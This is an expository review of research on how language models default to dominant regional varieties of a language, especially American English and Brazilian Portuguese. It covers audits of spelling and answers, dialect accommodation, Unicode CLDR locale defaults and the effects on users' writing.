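A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Nayeem and Rafiei gave models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and compared the probabilities. They averaged the negative logarithm of the probability over each sentence's tokens, so a higher number means a less probable sentence. They kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, so that the tokenizer didn't make one version longer than the other.

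All ten models tested gave the British version a lower probability, with an average gap of between 0.19 and 0.42 in natural log-probability per token. In a five-token sentence, a gap of 0.2 per token adds up to 1, which makes the American sentence about 2.7 times as probable as the British one. The sentences are artificial, but nothing in them suggests a British writer, and a default applies when such cues are missing.

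Finally, the researchers asked ten models 600 questions, half from real search queries and half from a Reddit forum, and told them to answer in English in 50 words. They had removed every question containing a word from their list, so that the questions would not suggest a variety of English. Between 66% and 79% of the replies were classified as American, depending on the model and the type of question. GPT-4o had the highest share for both types.

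"Came out as American" is the verdict of a classifier called DiAlign. It cuts a reply into n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, here two to five. It then looks up how often each sequence occurs in American and in British books in the Google Books collection. Each sequence counts towards the variety in which it is more frequent, with this weight:

> weight = |log₂(American frequency ÷ British frequency)| × (difference between the frequencies ÷ their sum)

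The classifier multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the sequence contains a word from the list of pairs. Suppose "at the weekend" has a frequency of 2 in American books and 8 in British ones. The logarithm of 2/8 is −2 and the second factor is 6/10, so the phrase adds 1.2 to the British side. If "favorite color" has the reverse frequencies, it adds 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 to the American side. A reply with only these two phrases would be 60% American, so the classifier would label it American.

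Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost's American news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It classified 93.2% of them correctly. The published figures imply that it mislabelled about 10% of the British passages as American and just under 4% of the American ones as British. If it makes errors at the same rates on model output, they hardly affect the result, since a measured American share of 79% corresponds to a true share of 80%, and a measured 66% to a true 65%.

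A bigger uncertainty is what the label means. DiAlign will nearly always label a 50-word answer about volcanoes American or British, even though a British reader may notice nothing foreign in it. The 79% therefore describes a lean in phrasing, and the share of replies with a visible Americanism could be much lower. The same classifier labelled between 72% and 80% of the documents sampled from the six raw-text collections as American. By this measure, the models' English is about as American as their training text.

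### Which stage is responsible?

The American advantage at every stage could come entirely from the raw text, with later stages passing it on, or post-training could add to it. Some evidence suggests that post-training does add to it. In all five model families for which Nayeem and Rafiei could compare a base version with a post-trained one, the penalty for British spelling was higher after post-training. In StableLM it nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.40. Together with the rise in American answers in LocQA, this makes post-training a plausible contributor to the American advantage in both facts and form.

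But neither group built a model twice with only one thing changed, so their results can't separate the causes. The versions in each pair differ in data and training methods, and any of these differences might matter. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge this and name the missing experiments, including retraining on rebalanced data and swapping the tokenizer.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a different factor, using their labelled and unlabelled news articles. The labels helped slightly at three billion parameters and even less at one billion, where the benefit was 1.7 percentage points. In further runs, the web address alone gave most of the benefit in predicting regional text, presumably because it reveals the outlet and often the country.

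Models trained on text from three of the four continents predicted text from the missing continent less well, with or without labels. Labels can help a model sort its training text, but they can't make up for countries that hardly appear in it. Whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

### Newer models

The newest models in LocQA are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all from 2025. Nayeem and Rafiei tested replies from an older generation, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers have since replaced all of these. The larger open models in LocQA had a stronger American bias than the smaller ones, which is some reason to expect the default to persist.

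Results on later models are sparse. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gives an example from Gemini 3.1. When a user sends a photograph of a basket of eggs and asks about the quantity, the model answers "some" by default. Hints that the user is American, such as the name Michael and a remark about bluegrass music, don't change the answer, which suggests that the default already suits an American. Brazilian hints change it to "half". However, the answer returns to "some" when the user says "I am from Brazil", so an unchanged answer is weak evidence of an American default.

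*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and used them to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. About 9% of replies assumed American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to a country.

This figure does not mean that the default has weakened since LocQA. Many of the questions have the same answer everywhere, such as whether e-cigarette batteries can explode, and these give a model little chance to assume a country. All the questions were in English, and assuming the United States will have suited some of the people who wrote them. The judge was again a model, and it missed about a quarter of the cases that human annotators had marked across all the kinds of failure in the study.

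When Ceron and colleagues let the models search the web, the overall failure rate rose to 13%. It fell for Gemini, so it must have risen for at least one of the other two. Searching for an English question that names no country probably returns many American pages, which the model can then use to support its assumption that the user is American.

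## Can a model tell the user's centre from the message, and should it match it?

Most of the audits so far left hints about the user's country out of their questions, but real messages often contain one. Someone who asks about repainting a *flat* or mentions a price in rupees has already narrowed down the likely countries, and the settings of the product the model runs in may provide more information.

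*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) opens with a brain teaser about the colour of a football. If the question uses the American spelling *color*, the ball is probably brown. If it uses *colour*, the user probably means the black and white ball used in soccer. Jin and colleagues call it implicit personalisation when a model infers the user's background from the way a question is put and tailors the answer to it. The inference can be wrong, because Australians also write *colour* and may mean the red ball used in Australian rules football.

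### The signals and their gaps

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The set of possible centres | Spanish still leaves about 20 countries |
| Script | Sometimes a smaller set: traditional Chinese characters suggest Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau | Mainland China and Singapore both use simplified characters |
| Spelling | A family of standards | Many countries write *colour* |
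| Regional words | Often a country, as with *autocarro* or *Jänner* | People keep their words when they move |
| Currency | The country the question concerns | Travellers and importers ask about foreign money, and many countries use the euro |
| Place names | The place the question concerns | The user may live elsewhere |
| Device settings | Preferred language, units and date format | Many people never change the factory settings |
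| Approximate location | Where the device seems to be | Travel and VPNs mislead it, and it doesn't show where someone pays tax |
| Memory of past chats | Facts the user has already given | Old facts go out of date, and families share accounts |

Some of these signals describe the writer and others describe the subject. A Londoner planning a trip to Jaipur will mention rupees and still expect British spelling. For factual questions, the subject often matters more. The answer to a question about property tax on a flat in Lisbon depends on Portuguese law, wherever the owner lives.

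### One estimate, worked through

Bayes' rule combines signals like these by multiplying each country's starting share of users by the probability that someone there would write such a message, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 users have each written either *color* or *colour* in an English message.

| Country | Users | Probability of *colour* | Users who write *colour* | Share of those users |
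|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 2% | 10 | 2% |
| India | 200 | 80% | 160 | 36% |
| Britain | 140 | 95% | 133 | 30% |
| Australia | 80 | 95% | 76 | 17% |
| Nigeria | 80 | 80% | 64 | 14% |

The spelling almost rules out the United States but does little to distinguish the other four countries from one another. India is the best single guess, but it would be wrong 64% of the time.

Suppose the message also mentions rupees, as 5% of the Indian messages do and 0.1% of the others. Of the 443 people who wrote *colour*, 8 in India and about 0.3 elsewhere would also mention rupees, so the probability that the user is in India rises to 97%.

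This near-certainty depends on which countries are on the list. Pakistan also has a rupee, and adding 60 Pakistani users with the same habits as the Indian ones lowers the probability of India to 75%. A country left off the list can never be the answer. The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent. Someone who mentions a hotel in Jaipur is quite likely to also mention rupees, so counting both at full strength would overstate the probability of India.

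How certain the model needs to be depends on what it is choosing. The word *colour* alone justifies British-style spelling in the reply, because 98% of the people who wrote it are in countries where that spelling is usual, but the word is far too weak a basis for choosing an emergency number. Even the 97% could mislead, since an Indian nurse in Leeds who sends rupees home needs 999 in an emergency.

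Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but researchers can test whether such cues change their replies. Jin and colleagues define implicit personalisation as the causal effect of a user's background on the distribution of replies when the meaning of the question stays the same. They can't directly set what a model infers about the user, so they rewrite each question in another group's style and compare the paired replies statistically. This method can show that a model tailors its answers, but not that the tailoring is correct. A rewrite may also change the tone as well as the apparent background.

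### Migrants, learners and people who adapt

A learner's spelling mostly reflects their textbook. Someone who studied British English at school in Warsaw may still write *colour* after moving to Chicago. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, PULSE, that treats origin and proficiency separately. Each pair of languages has six types of bilingual user, based on two possible first languages and three levels of skill in the second. The researchers generated ten past conversations for each type. A model has to infer the user's type from a conversation, then answer a new question that mixes the two languages. The users are synthetic, but real users may also write in a language that is their second choice.

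Speakers from smaller centres may adapt to a machine as they do to people from a dominant centre, so an Austrian may type *Januar* instead of *Jänner*. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites research on speakers of African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. The speakers changed their speech so that voice technology would understand them, and found this frustrating. If such habits are common, users' messages make the dominant centre look even more common than it is, and a model that relies on those messages will serve the smaller centres less than their numbers warrant.

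### Stereotypes and privacy

Regional language can also lead a model to infer more than the user's centre. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied words from a Dutch urban youth variety that draws on Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Models consistently linked these words to people with a migration background, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. Human participants made the same association. Of the 90 people recruited, 21 gave inconsistent answers when asked twice whether they used the variety, so even a direct question would not always show who speaks it.

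An association between certain words and migration partly reflects who uses those words. Other associations are plainly harmful. Oldenhof and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Minh Duc Bui and others in which models described speakers of German dialects as uneducated or careless, and these judgements carried over into simulated hiring decisions.

A model's response can also depend on whether the user states their identity or only suggests it by the way they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a profile stating that the user was Black, White or Singaporean. Others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American English (AAE) or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In the one model that refused any requests, the Black profile led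 to more refusals than the White one, while the dialect prompts led to few. Replies to the dialect prompts also softened negative material less.

Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety training that reacts to explicit identity words. Their results only partly support this. Most of the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and Standard English prompts without a profile also produced few of them. The presence of a profile therefore seems to explain more of the difference than the dialect does. If a product notices Singlish and saves "the user is Singaporean" to memory, it turns a cue into a profile, and the model may treat the two differently.

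Telling a model where a user is from can also make its answers less accurate. Haq and Saldías describe work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately when a short biography presented the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Those models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that more information about a user always helps.

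Another objection is privacy, since guessing a user's nationality can amount to guessing their ethnicity or immigration status, which they may have had good reason not to mention. Users also can't correct a guess they never see. Jin and colleagues propose asking whether a tailored reply does more good than a general one, whether tailoring breaks privacy or discrimination law, and whether users know about it and consent to it. They consider it beneficial to adapt to British or American English, but unethical to give poorer users worse educational help.

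Matching the user's spelling passes these tests easily because it uses only what the person has just typed and requires no record. Storing a presumed nationality is much harder to defend. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied personalisation based on questionnaires and summaries of past chats, sensibly instructed the model to use the information provided but not to speculate further about the person. The study did not test how users would have fared without that instruction.

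### Matching without guessing

A model can also follow the regional forms in the message without guessing the user's country. If the user writes *colour*, so does the model, whether the user is in Lagos or Leeds. Matching the user's variety is therefore a separate strategy from serving the dominant centre, explicit selection and a neutral default. It settles only the form of a reply, because the language of a message is a poor guide to whose law applies. It also does not help when a message contains no regional forms.

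People do something similar in conversation, and linguists call it accommodation. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on the theory that Howard Giles and others developed to explain it. Speakers converge, or reduce the differences between themselves and the other person, to win approval. They diverge to stress a difference, or maintain their own way of speaking. They tend to converge towards the variety with higher status. Too much convergence becomes caricature, which listeners find demeaning. A rival explanation is priming, in which people more or less automatically reuse forms they have just heard. Priming predicts convergence towards every variety, whatever its status.

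Language models adapt their style to the conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), by Terra Blevins and colleagues, tested open models on human dialogues and found that they often matched the style more closely than people did. The patterns in individual word categories differed from human ones, so the cause is probably different too. Blevins's *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined existing conversations between people and chatbots and again found that the chatbots matched their users' style too closely.

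A chatbot can, however, match a user's chatty tone without matching their variety of English, for example by writing *color* to someone who writes *colour*. When Kou and colleagues applied earlier style measures based on function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, the scores barely changed between varieties.

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language variety, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted ten distinctive features of each variety. The replies to American messages had 78% as many of these features as the messages, and the replies to British messages had 72%. For the other eight varieties, the figure ranged from 16% for Indian English to 2% for Jamaican English. The British figure overstates how well the model matched British English, because most of the features it kept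 are also normal in American English. The share of texts with British spelling was 40 percentage points lower in the replies than in the British messages.

### Where the matching disappears

Kou and colleagues followed 10 open model lineages, each a series of released versions of one model, to find out which stage of training removes the user's variety. They wrote 287 requests and rendered each in Standard American English and in six other varieties: British and Australian English, AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. The main measure compares replies to two versions of the same request:

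> convergence ratio = (extra regional features in the reply to the regional version) ÷ (extra regional features in the regional version itself)

"Extra" means more than in the Standard American version of the request, or in the reply to that version. Suppose the British requests contain 3 more British spellings per 100 words than the American ones, and the replies to the British requests contain 0.5 more than the replies to the American ones. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do. Words that a reply copies from the request don't count.

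In the base version of the model OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling was 0.171. It fell to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample replies, and to 0.058 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. A final stage of reinforcement learning left it at 0.060. Preference training lowered the ratio for British spelling in 9 of the 10 lineages, and the ratio for informal language in all 10. Base models barely reproduced AAE grammar, and after post-training the ratio was close to zero.

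The models could still write in African American English (AAE). When asked to do so, OLMo-2-7B produced AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default. A general instruction to match the user's style helped less, raising the ratio for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104.

Kou and colleagues tested five deployed chatbots in October 2026 and found a similar pattern. Ratios for British spelling ranged from 0.089 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.207 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no chatbot's ratio for AAE exceeded 0.009. Surprisingly, though, the chatbots often answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.502. Post-training evidently doesn't have to remove every variety that lacks prestige.

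### What the training rewards

Two models that answer everyone in Standard English may still have learned different preferences. To detect this, Kou and colleagues measured how much a stage of training changed the probability of each reply in pairs that differed only in regional features.

> matching bonus = (change in favour of the regional reply, for a user of that variety) − (change in favour of the regional reply, for a user of Standard English)

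The changes are in log-probability per token. A positive bonus means training made the model more likely to match that user. After adjustment for the length of each reply and how probable it was before training, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all 10 lineages, by an average of 0.020.

Training favoured British spelling over AAE mostly by discouraging the model from matching AAE. The bonus for AAE was negative in 9 of 10 lineages, while the bonus for British spelling was close to zero in most.

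The result is also less secure than "all 10" suggests. Kou and colleagues added this test after registering their predictions. The analysis they had registered in advance pointed the same way in 9 lineages, but was statistically clear in only 2. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite preference. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so prestige may not be the cause. A model might learn to avoid *who keep dragging me* because it resembles a mistake, which *colour* does not. (Treating dialect grammar as a mistake is of course part of how a variety loses prestige.)

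### Training a model to match

Kou and colleagues then tried to teach matching directly. They took a model's ordinary reply and made two further versions, one with about as much dialect as the user's message and one with dialect in every sentence. From these they built three kinds of preference pair:

- For a dialect user, the matched reply beats the standard one, which discourages ignoring the user's variety.
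- For a dialect user, the matched reply beats the one full of dialect, which discourages exaggeration.
- For a Standard English user, the standard reply beats the one full of dialect, which discourages imposing dialect on people who don't use it.

These "calibrated accommodation pairs" made up a third of the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, a small model. The training dialects were AAE and Singlish. The convergence ratio for features of these dialects left out of the training pairs rose by 0.173 more than in a control model, and Standard English users saw almost no additional dialect. A simpler recipe with only the first kind of pair, built in the same way, gained 0.201, but its Singlish replies had about ten times as many of the trained features as the users' messages.

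The team had registered five criteria for success before seeing any results, and the method failed three of them.

| Criterion | Result on OLMo-2-1B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Converge clearly more than the control on untrained features | Gain of 0.173, against a required 0.02 | Passed |
| Come closer to the user's amount of dialect than the simpler recipe | AAE replies had only 17% of the user's amount, no better than before | Failed |
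| Follow the user when the same request has more or less dialect | Followed weakly, and less than the simpler recipe | Failed |
| Keep following instructions as well as before | No loss | Passed |
| Use no more dialect than the control when asked for Standard English | 0.68 more features per 100 words | Failed |

The failure to follow the user's level of dialect is partly due to the metric, since the simpler recipe scored higher only by overshooting. The failure on explicit requests is more serious, because a person who asks for Standard English and still gets some Singlish has lost control over the reply. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017, so the method missed even the criterion it had passed on the small model.

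The experiment's training data also covered only dialects. No similar experiment has shown that preference pairs can restore British or Australian spelling, although spelling would be an easier and less disputed target.

### Imitation and caricature

Users might still dislike a model that succeeds by these measures. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, native speakers rated replies to the eight less prestigious varieties of English as more stereotyping and condescending than replies to American and British English. Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's style made the stereotyping worse. GPT-4 was warmer and understood the messages better than GPT-3.5, but its imitations were even more stereotyping.

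Sandoval and colleagues found a more favourable result for AAE. They showed 228 Black American annotators passages that began with a real person's words and continued with either the original text or a model's version. On a scale from −2 to +2, annotators generally disagreed that the models' text was mocking. The exception was Llama 3's continuations of posts from X, which scored +0.14, compared with −0.79 for the human originals.

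The models tended to overuse AAE features. Annotators rated GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews at 1.18 for the presence of these features, against 0.18 for the real speech. One Mixtral passage that an annotator found strongly mocking spelled "was" as *wuz*, which doesn't change the pronunciation and only makes the speaker look illiterate.

Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models real examples to follow, because the models did badly without them. They also had the models continue a person's own words, whereas Fleisig and colleagues had them answer a person. Autocomplete in someone's dialect helps them sound like themselves, but an assistant that answers in that dialect is like a stranger imitating their accent.

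### What speakers want

Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including a work assistant, a customer service bot, an online course and autocomplete for email and text messages. For each, participants could choose mainstream American English always, African American English always, automatic detection, a switch between the two, or no preference.

Most answers favoured either mainstream English or the switch. Participants preferred mainstream English for email and other formal uses, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic detection, which is effectively what matching is, was more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere. The sample was small and fairly well educated, and the results can't be extended to Singaporeans or Nigerians. Still, they are evidence against making imitation the default for AAE, and for letting people ask for it.

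Matching a national standard raises no similar problem. Dictionaries record British spelling, schools teach it, and people use it in formal writing as well as with friends. A British user who gets *colour* back is unlikely to feel mocked, or even to notice. Speakers of AAE and Singlish use them mainly in informal speech with people who share them, and generally write in a standard variety when the occasion is formal. Understanding a dialect is always useful, but replying in it is a social act, and many speakers would rather decide for themselves when that happens.

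The boundary between standard and dialect is sometimes unclear, as the dispute over Austria's dictionary showed, and one message may contain both. A reference work the community accepts is a reasonable guide. If an Austrian user complains about *gatschig* ("mushy") snow in *Jänner* ("January"), the model should understand both words but repeat only *Jänner*, the standard one, unless the user invites dialect.

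## When is it reasonable to serve the largest centre?

Many messages contain no clue to which community the user belongs to. *Qual é o número da ambulância?* ("What is the ambulance number?") looks the same whether the writer is in São Paulo or Lisbon, but the answer is 192 in Brazil and 112 in Portugal. A model that has to give one number and knows nothing else will be right most often by giving Brazil's, because most people who write Portuguese are Brazilian.

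### The argument from numbers

If all mistakes are equally bad, the calculation is short:

> share of users mismatched = 1 − (share of users who belong to the centre served)

Serving the centre with the most users therefore always produces the fewest mismatches. The table below applies this to the four most populous countries where Portuguese is an official language. The populations are approximate, and the rates of use are invented.

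| Country | Inhabitants (millions) | Share of inhabitants | Rate of use | Users (millions) | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 213 | 71% | 40% | 85.2 | 88% |
| Angola | 39 | 13% | 10% | 3.9 | 4% |
| Mozambique | 36 | 12% | 5% | 1.8 | 2% |
| Portugal | 11 | 4% | 50% | 5.5 | 6% |

Defaulting to Brazilian Portuguese gives the wrong standard to 29% of the inhabitants of Portuguese-speaking countries, but to only 12% of users. Inhabitants are a poor measure because many Angolans and Mozambicans don't speak Portuguese. Under almost any assumption about who uses a general-purpose assistant, Brazilians would be the largest group of Portuguese speakers using it. Even if everyone in Portugal used it and only one Brazilian in ten did, Brazilian users would outnumber those in Portugal by about two to one.

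The relevant count is the product's own users, who may differ greatly from Portuguese speakers as a whole. If 95% of a Lisbon bank's customers live in Portugal, a Brazilian default is wrong for at least 95% of them. But the default can also distort this count. Angolans may use an assistant less because it keeps giving them Brazilian answers, and their low numbers then seem to justify keeping the Brazilian default.

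Which centre comes second also depends on what the model is choosing. The written Portuguese of Angola and Mozambique is closer to Portugal's standard than to Brazil's, and a software data file from IBM (2015) bases Timor-Leste's Portuguese on Portugal's. Portugal's spelling therefore suits about 86 million of the inhabitants in the table, but Portugal is the smallest of the four if the model is choosing which country's law to assume.

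Serving the largest centre should produce the fewest mismatches, but there may still be many. The page *es 419* on the translation platform Weblate lists about 364 million speakers of Latin American Spanish. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants and Spain almost 50 million, so a Mexican default would be wrong for roughly two thirds of Spanish speakers whenever the answer differs by country.

### Comprehension and fluency

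Supporters of the largest centre can also argue that more people understand its variety than any other. Speakers of smaller varieties meet the larger one in films, on television and online more often than its speakers meet theirs. The interviews with speakers of Sweden's and Finland's Swedish showed the same imbalance in what people knew about each other's variety, though knowing about a variety is not quite the same as understanding it.

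Software designers also allow for one-way comprehension between languages. The Unicode Consortium publishes data that help a program choose a substitute when it lacks the user's language. For a reader of Breton, a Celtic language of north-western France, the best substitute is French, although Breton is more closely related to Welsh. A French reader would probably not understand Breton, so the match works in only one direction.

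Comprehension helps only with form, since a perfectly clear sentence can still give a reader in Lisbon the wrong ambulance number.

Models probably also write the largest variety best, because their training data contains more of it. The evidence is indirect. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models assign a higher probability to American spellings than to British ones, but a more probable sentence isn't necessarily better. The gap also matters less as models improve, since a model can write excellent British English even if it writes American English slightly more readily.

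### How software completes a bare language code

Ordinary software has long used a similar rule. A program may receive only a two-letter code, such as "pt" for Portuguese, and have to work out the script and country. The Unicode Consortium's table of "likely subtags" (subtags are the components of a language tag, such as the "PT" in "pt-PT") supplies the missing parts. The table is part of the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR). According to Unicode CLDR's *CLDR 48 Release Note* (2025), all major software systems use CLDR data, including those on every mobile phone.

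| Code | Completed tag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pt | pt-Latn-BR | Portuguese in Latin script, Brazil |
| en | en-Latn-US | English in Latin script, United States |
| es | es-Latn-ES | Spanish in Latin script, Spain |
| zh | zh-Hans-CN | Chinese in simplified characters, mainland China |

A programmer can apply the table with a single command. The manual for PHP, a widely used programming language, gives the example of *Locale::addLikelySubtags* turning "en" into "en_Latn_US".

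The program starts by tidying the tag, for instance by replacing outdated codes. If the language, script and region are all present, it adds nothing. Otherwise it searches the table for an entry, trying these combinations in order and stopping at the first match:

1. language, script and region
2. language and script
3. language and region
4. language alone

It then fills in only the missing parts of the tag. "zh-TW", for Chinese in Taiwan, has its own entry and becomes "zh-Hant-TW", with traditional characters. "pt-PT" keeps Portugal and gains only the Latin script. The default therefore never overrides a region that someone has specified, whereas a language model's habits can.

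### The likely region isn't always the largest

Unicode CLDR's *Default Content*, a guide for the linguists who supply the data, says that a language's default region is "typically" the one with the most speakers. This holds for Portuguese (Brazil), English (the United States) and Chinese (mainland China), but the default for Spanish is Spain, which does not have the most speakers. A JavaScript test by Bargull (2018), for example, requires a program to drop the "ES" from a tag that begins "es-ES", because "es" already implies Spain. A likely reason for this default is the standing of Spain's variety as the original one. If so, the choice follows prestige rather than number of speakers.

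Which group is largest depends on what is counted. Most Punjabi speakers live in Pakistan, but the 2025 release made Gurmukhi, the script used in India, primary because most written Punjabi uses it. This seems right for software that displays text, and it supports counting an assistant's users rather than inhabitants. The same release changed the likely language of Belarus to Russian, "reflecting modern usage". This makes the guess more accurate, but it also means that as fewer people use a smaller language, software becomes a little less likely to offer it.

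Some entries are mistakes. Brawer, in *Likely region for Malay should be Malaysia, not Togo*, pointed out that the table matched one of the codes for Malay to Togo. The Consortium describes the table as heuristic and expects it to change. Because the table is public, someone could notice the error and report it. A language model's default isn't listed anywhere, so finding it took audits with thousands of questions.

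Once a program knows the user's region, it no longer needs to default to the largest centre of the whole language. The Consortium's matching rules group regions into clusters and give priority to a leading variety within each. For example, if the available varieties are the English of Guam, the United States, India and Britain, an English speaker in Saudi Arabia gets British English. An assistant could do something similar for a user who writes *colour*, by serving the largest centre consistent with the message.

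### The same people, every time

Serving the largest centre means the same people always bear the errors. If the default is wrong for 29% of people, those people get the wrong standard every time, rather than everyone getting it 29% of the time. When an assistant defaults to Brazilian Portuguese, for example, Brazilians never meet a mismatch, while people in Portugal meet one whenever the two countries differ.

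The model could choose among the four countries at random, in proportion to their populations. This would spread the errors, but it would have a serious drawback.

| Rule | Wrong for a Brazilian | Wrong for someone in Portugal | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve Brazil | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| Choose in proportion to inhabitants | 29% | 96% | 46% |
| Give each country an equal chance | 75% | 75% | 75% |

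The proportional lottery makes Brazilians much worse off and barely helps anyone in Portugal. The equal lottery treats everyone alike, but it gives each user the wrong standard three times out of four. Neither would be an improvement, and an assistant that switched between countries' standards from day to day would also be very frustrating to use.

A better reply is that the mismatch doesn't have to recur. If a user in Porto mentions Portugal once and the assistant remembers it, the user faces the mismatch once instead of repeatedly. But this depends on how well the assistant remembers, and the small chore of correcting it still falls entirely on people from the smaller centres.

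### Equal people or equal centres?

A majority default is also hard to reconcile with the principle that the standards of a pluricentric language are equal. CLDR's files illustrate Clyne's asymmetry, in which one of these equal standards becomes the norm. Each regional file lists only its differences from a more general one. The files for American English, Brazilian Portuguese and the German of Germany list none, because their data serve as the general data for English, Portuguese and German. Australian English is defined by its exceptions to "world" English, which is itself defined by its exceptions to the general English data.

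Defenders of serving the largest centre can answer that a filing system has to put someone first, and that counting people is also a form of equality because it gives each person the same weight. Giving each centre the same weight would make one person in Portugal count for about 19 Brazilians. The dispute is therefore over whether people or communities are entitled to equal treatment.

The claim of persons seems stronger for a single answer about an ambulance, because what matters is how many callers reach help. The claim of communities is stronger for a variety's long-term survival, which depends on institutions and public use as well as individual convenience. Counts of speakers don't always favour the powerful, since they put Brazil ahead of Portugal, the language's historical home, and would put Mexico ahead of Spain.

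### An experiment with Indian and American writers

The default may also change how people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The rest wrote without suggestions.

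The model's instructions named the topic but no country. In an earlier trial, adding "Give American suggestions" made little difference, because with or without it the model suggested Western things until the writer's text provided an Indian context. In the experiment, the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
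|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the same kind of program, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The researchers measured similarity by converting each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. The highest possible score was 1. The emails are the most telling result because they mention few festivals or dishes, so the programs had to rely on subtler differences. Those differences nearly disappeared when writers had suggestions. A program that always guessed "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails.

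Similarity alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Assisted Indian texts moved towards unassisted American texts by 0.22 standard deviations, and assisted American texts moved towards unassisted Indian texts by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and suggestions also made writers within each country more alike, so part of the effect is a general increase in similarity. Correcting grammar doesn't seem to explain the rest, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

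The changes in content are easiest to see in the essays on Diwali. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one with suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Changes in what people chose to write about were less clear. Three Indian essays written with suggestions were about sushi, compared with none written without them, but the share about Christmas rose only from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36.

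The shift in similarity is less certain than the statistics make it look. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, which gave 2,784 pairs without suggestions, but those pairs came from only 53 people and are not independent. Indians also relied more on the suggestions, which supplied 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans. This heavier use may explain some of their larger shift, though Agarwal and colleagues reasonably regard it as part of how the harm occurs.

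Their other main finding, that Americans benefit more, is weaker. Indians saved 35% of their time and Americans 30%, with no statistically clear difference. The American advantage appears only in the speed gained per accepted suggestion. The researchers limited that comparison to texts with up to seven accepted suggestions, because Indians accepted more of them and each further suggestion tends to help less. Indians did have slightly more work to do, editing suggestions in 63.5% of their texts, against 59.4% for Americans.

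### From users' text to training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which users accept Western suggestions and publish the result, developers train the next model on it, and that model's suggestions become more Western still. They add that small models trained to copy large ones may bring the bias to phones and remain there after the large models improve. The experiment measured only the start of this loop, the change in users' writing.

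Suppose 80% of English text comes from people who write American English and 20% from people who write British English, and everyone starts letting a model write half of their text.

- If the model always writes American English, the American share rises from 80% to 90%.
- If it writes American English 80% of the time for everyone, the share stays at 80%, but each group's writing becomes more mixed.
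- If it matches each user, nothing changes.

Always serving the majority therefore enlarges the majority, but British English doesn't necessarily disappear. As long as British writers keep writing half of their text themselves, in their own variety, the British share settles at 10%. It falls further only if people hand over more of their writing or change how they write unaided, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test what participants wrote afterwards. Present models may also be closer to the second case than the first, since Nayeem and Rafiei's classifier rated the models' English about as American as their training text.

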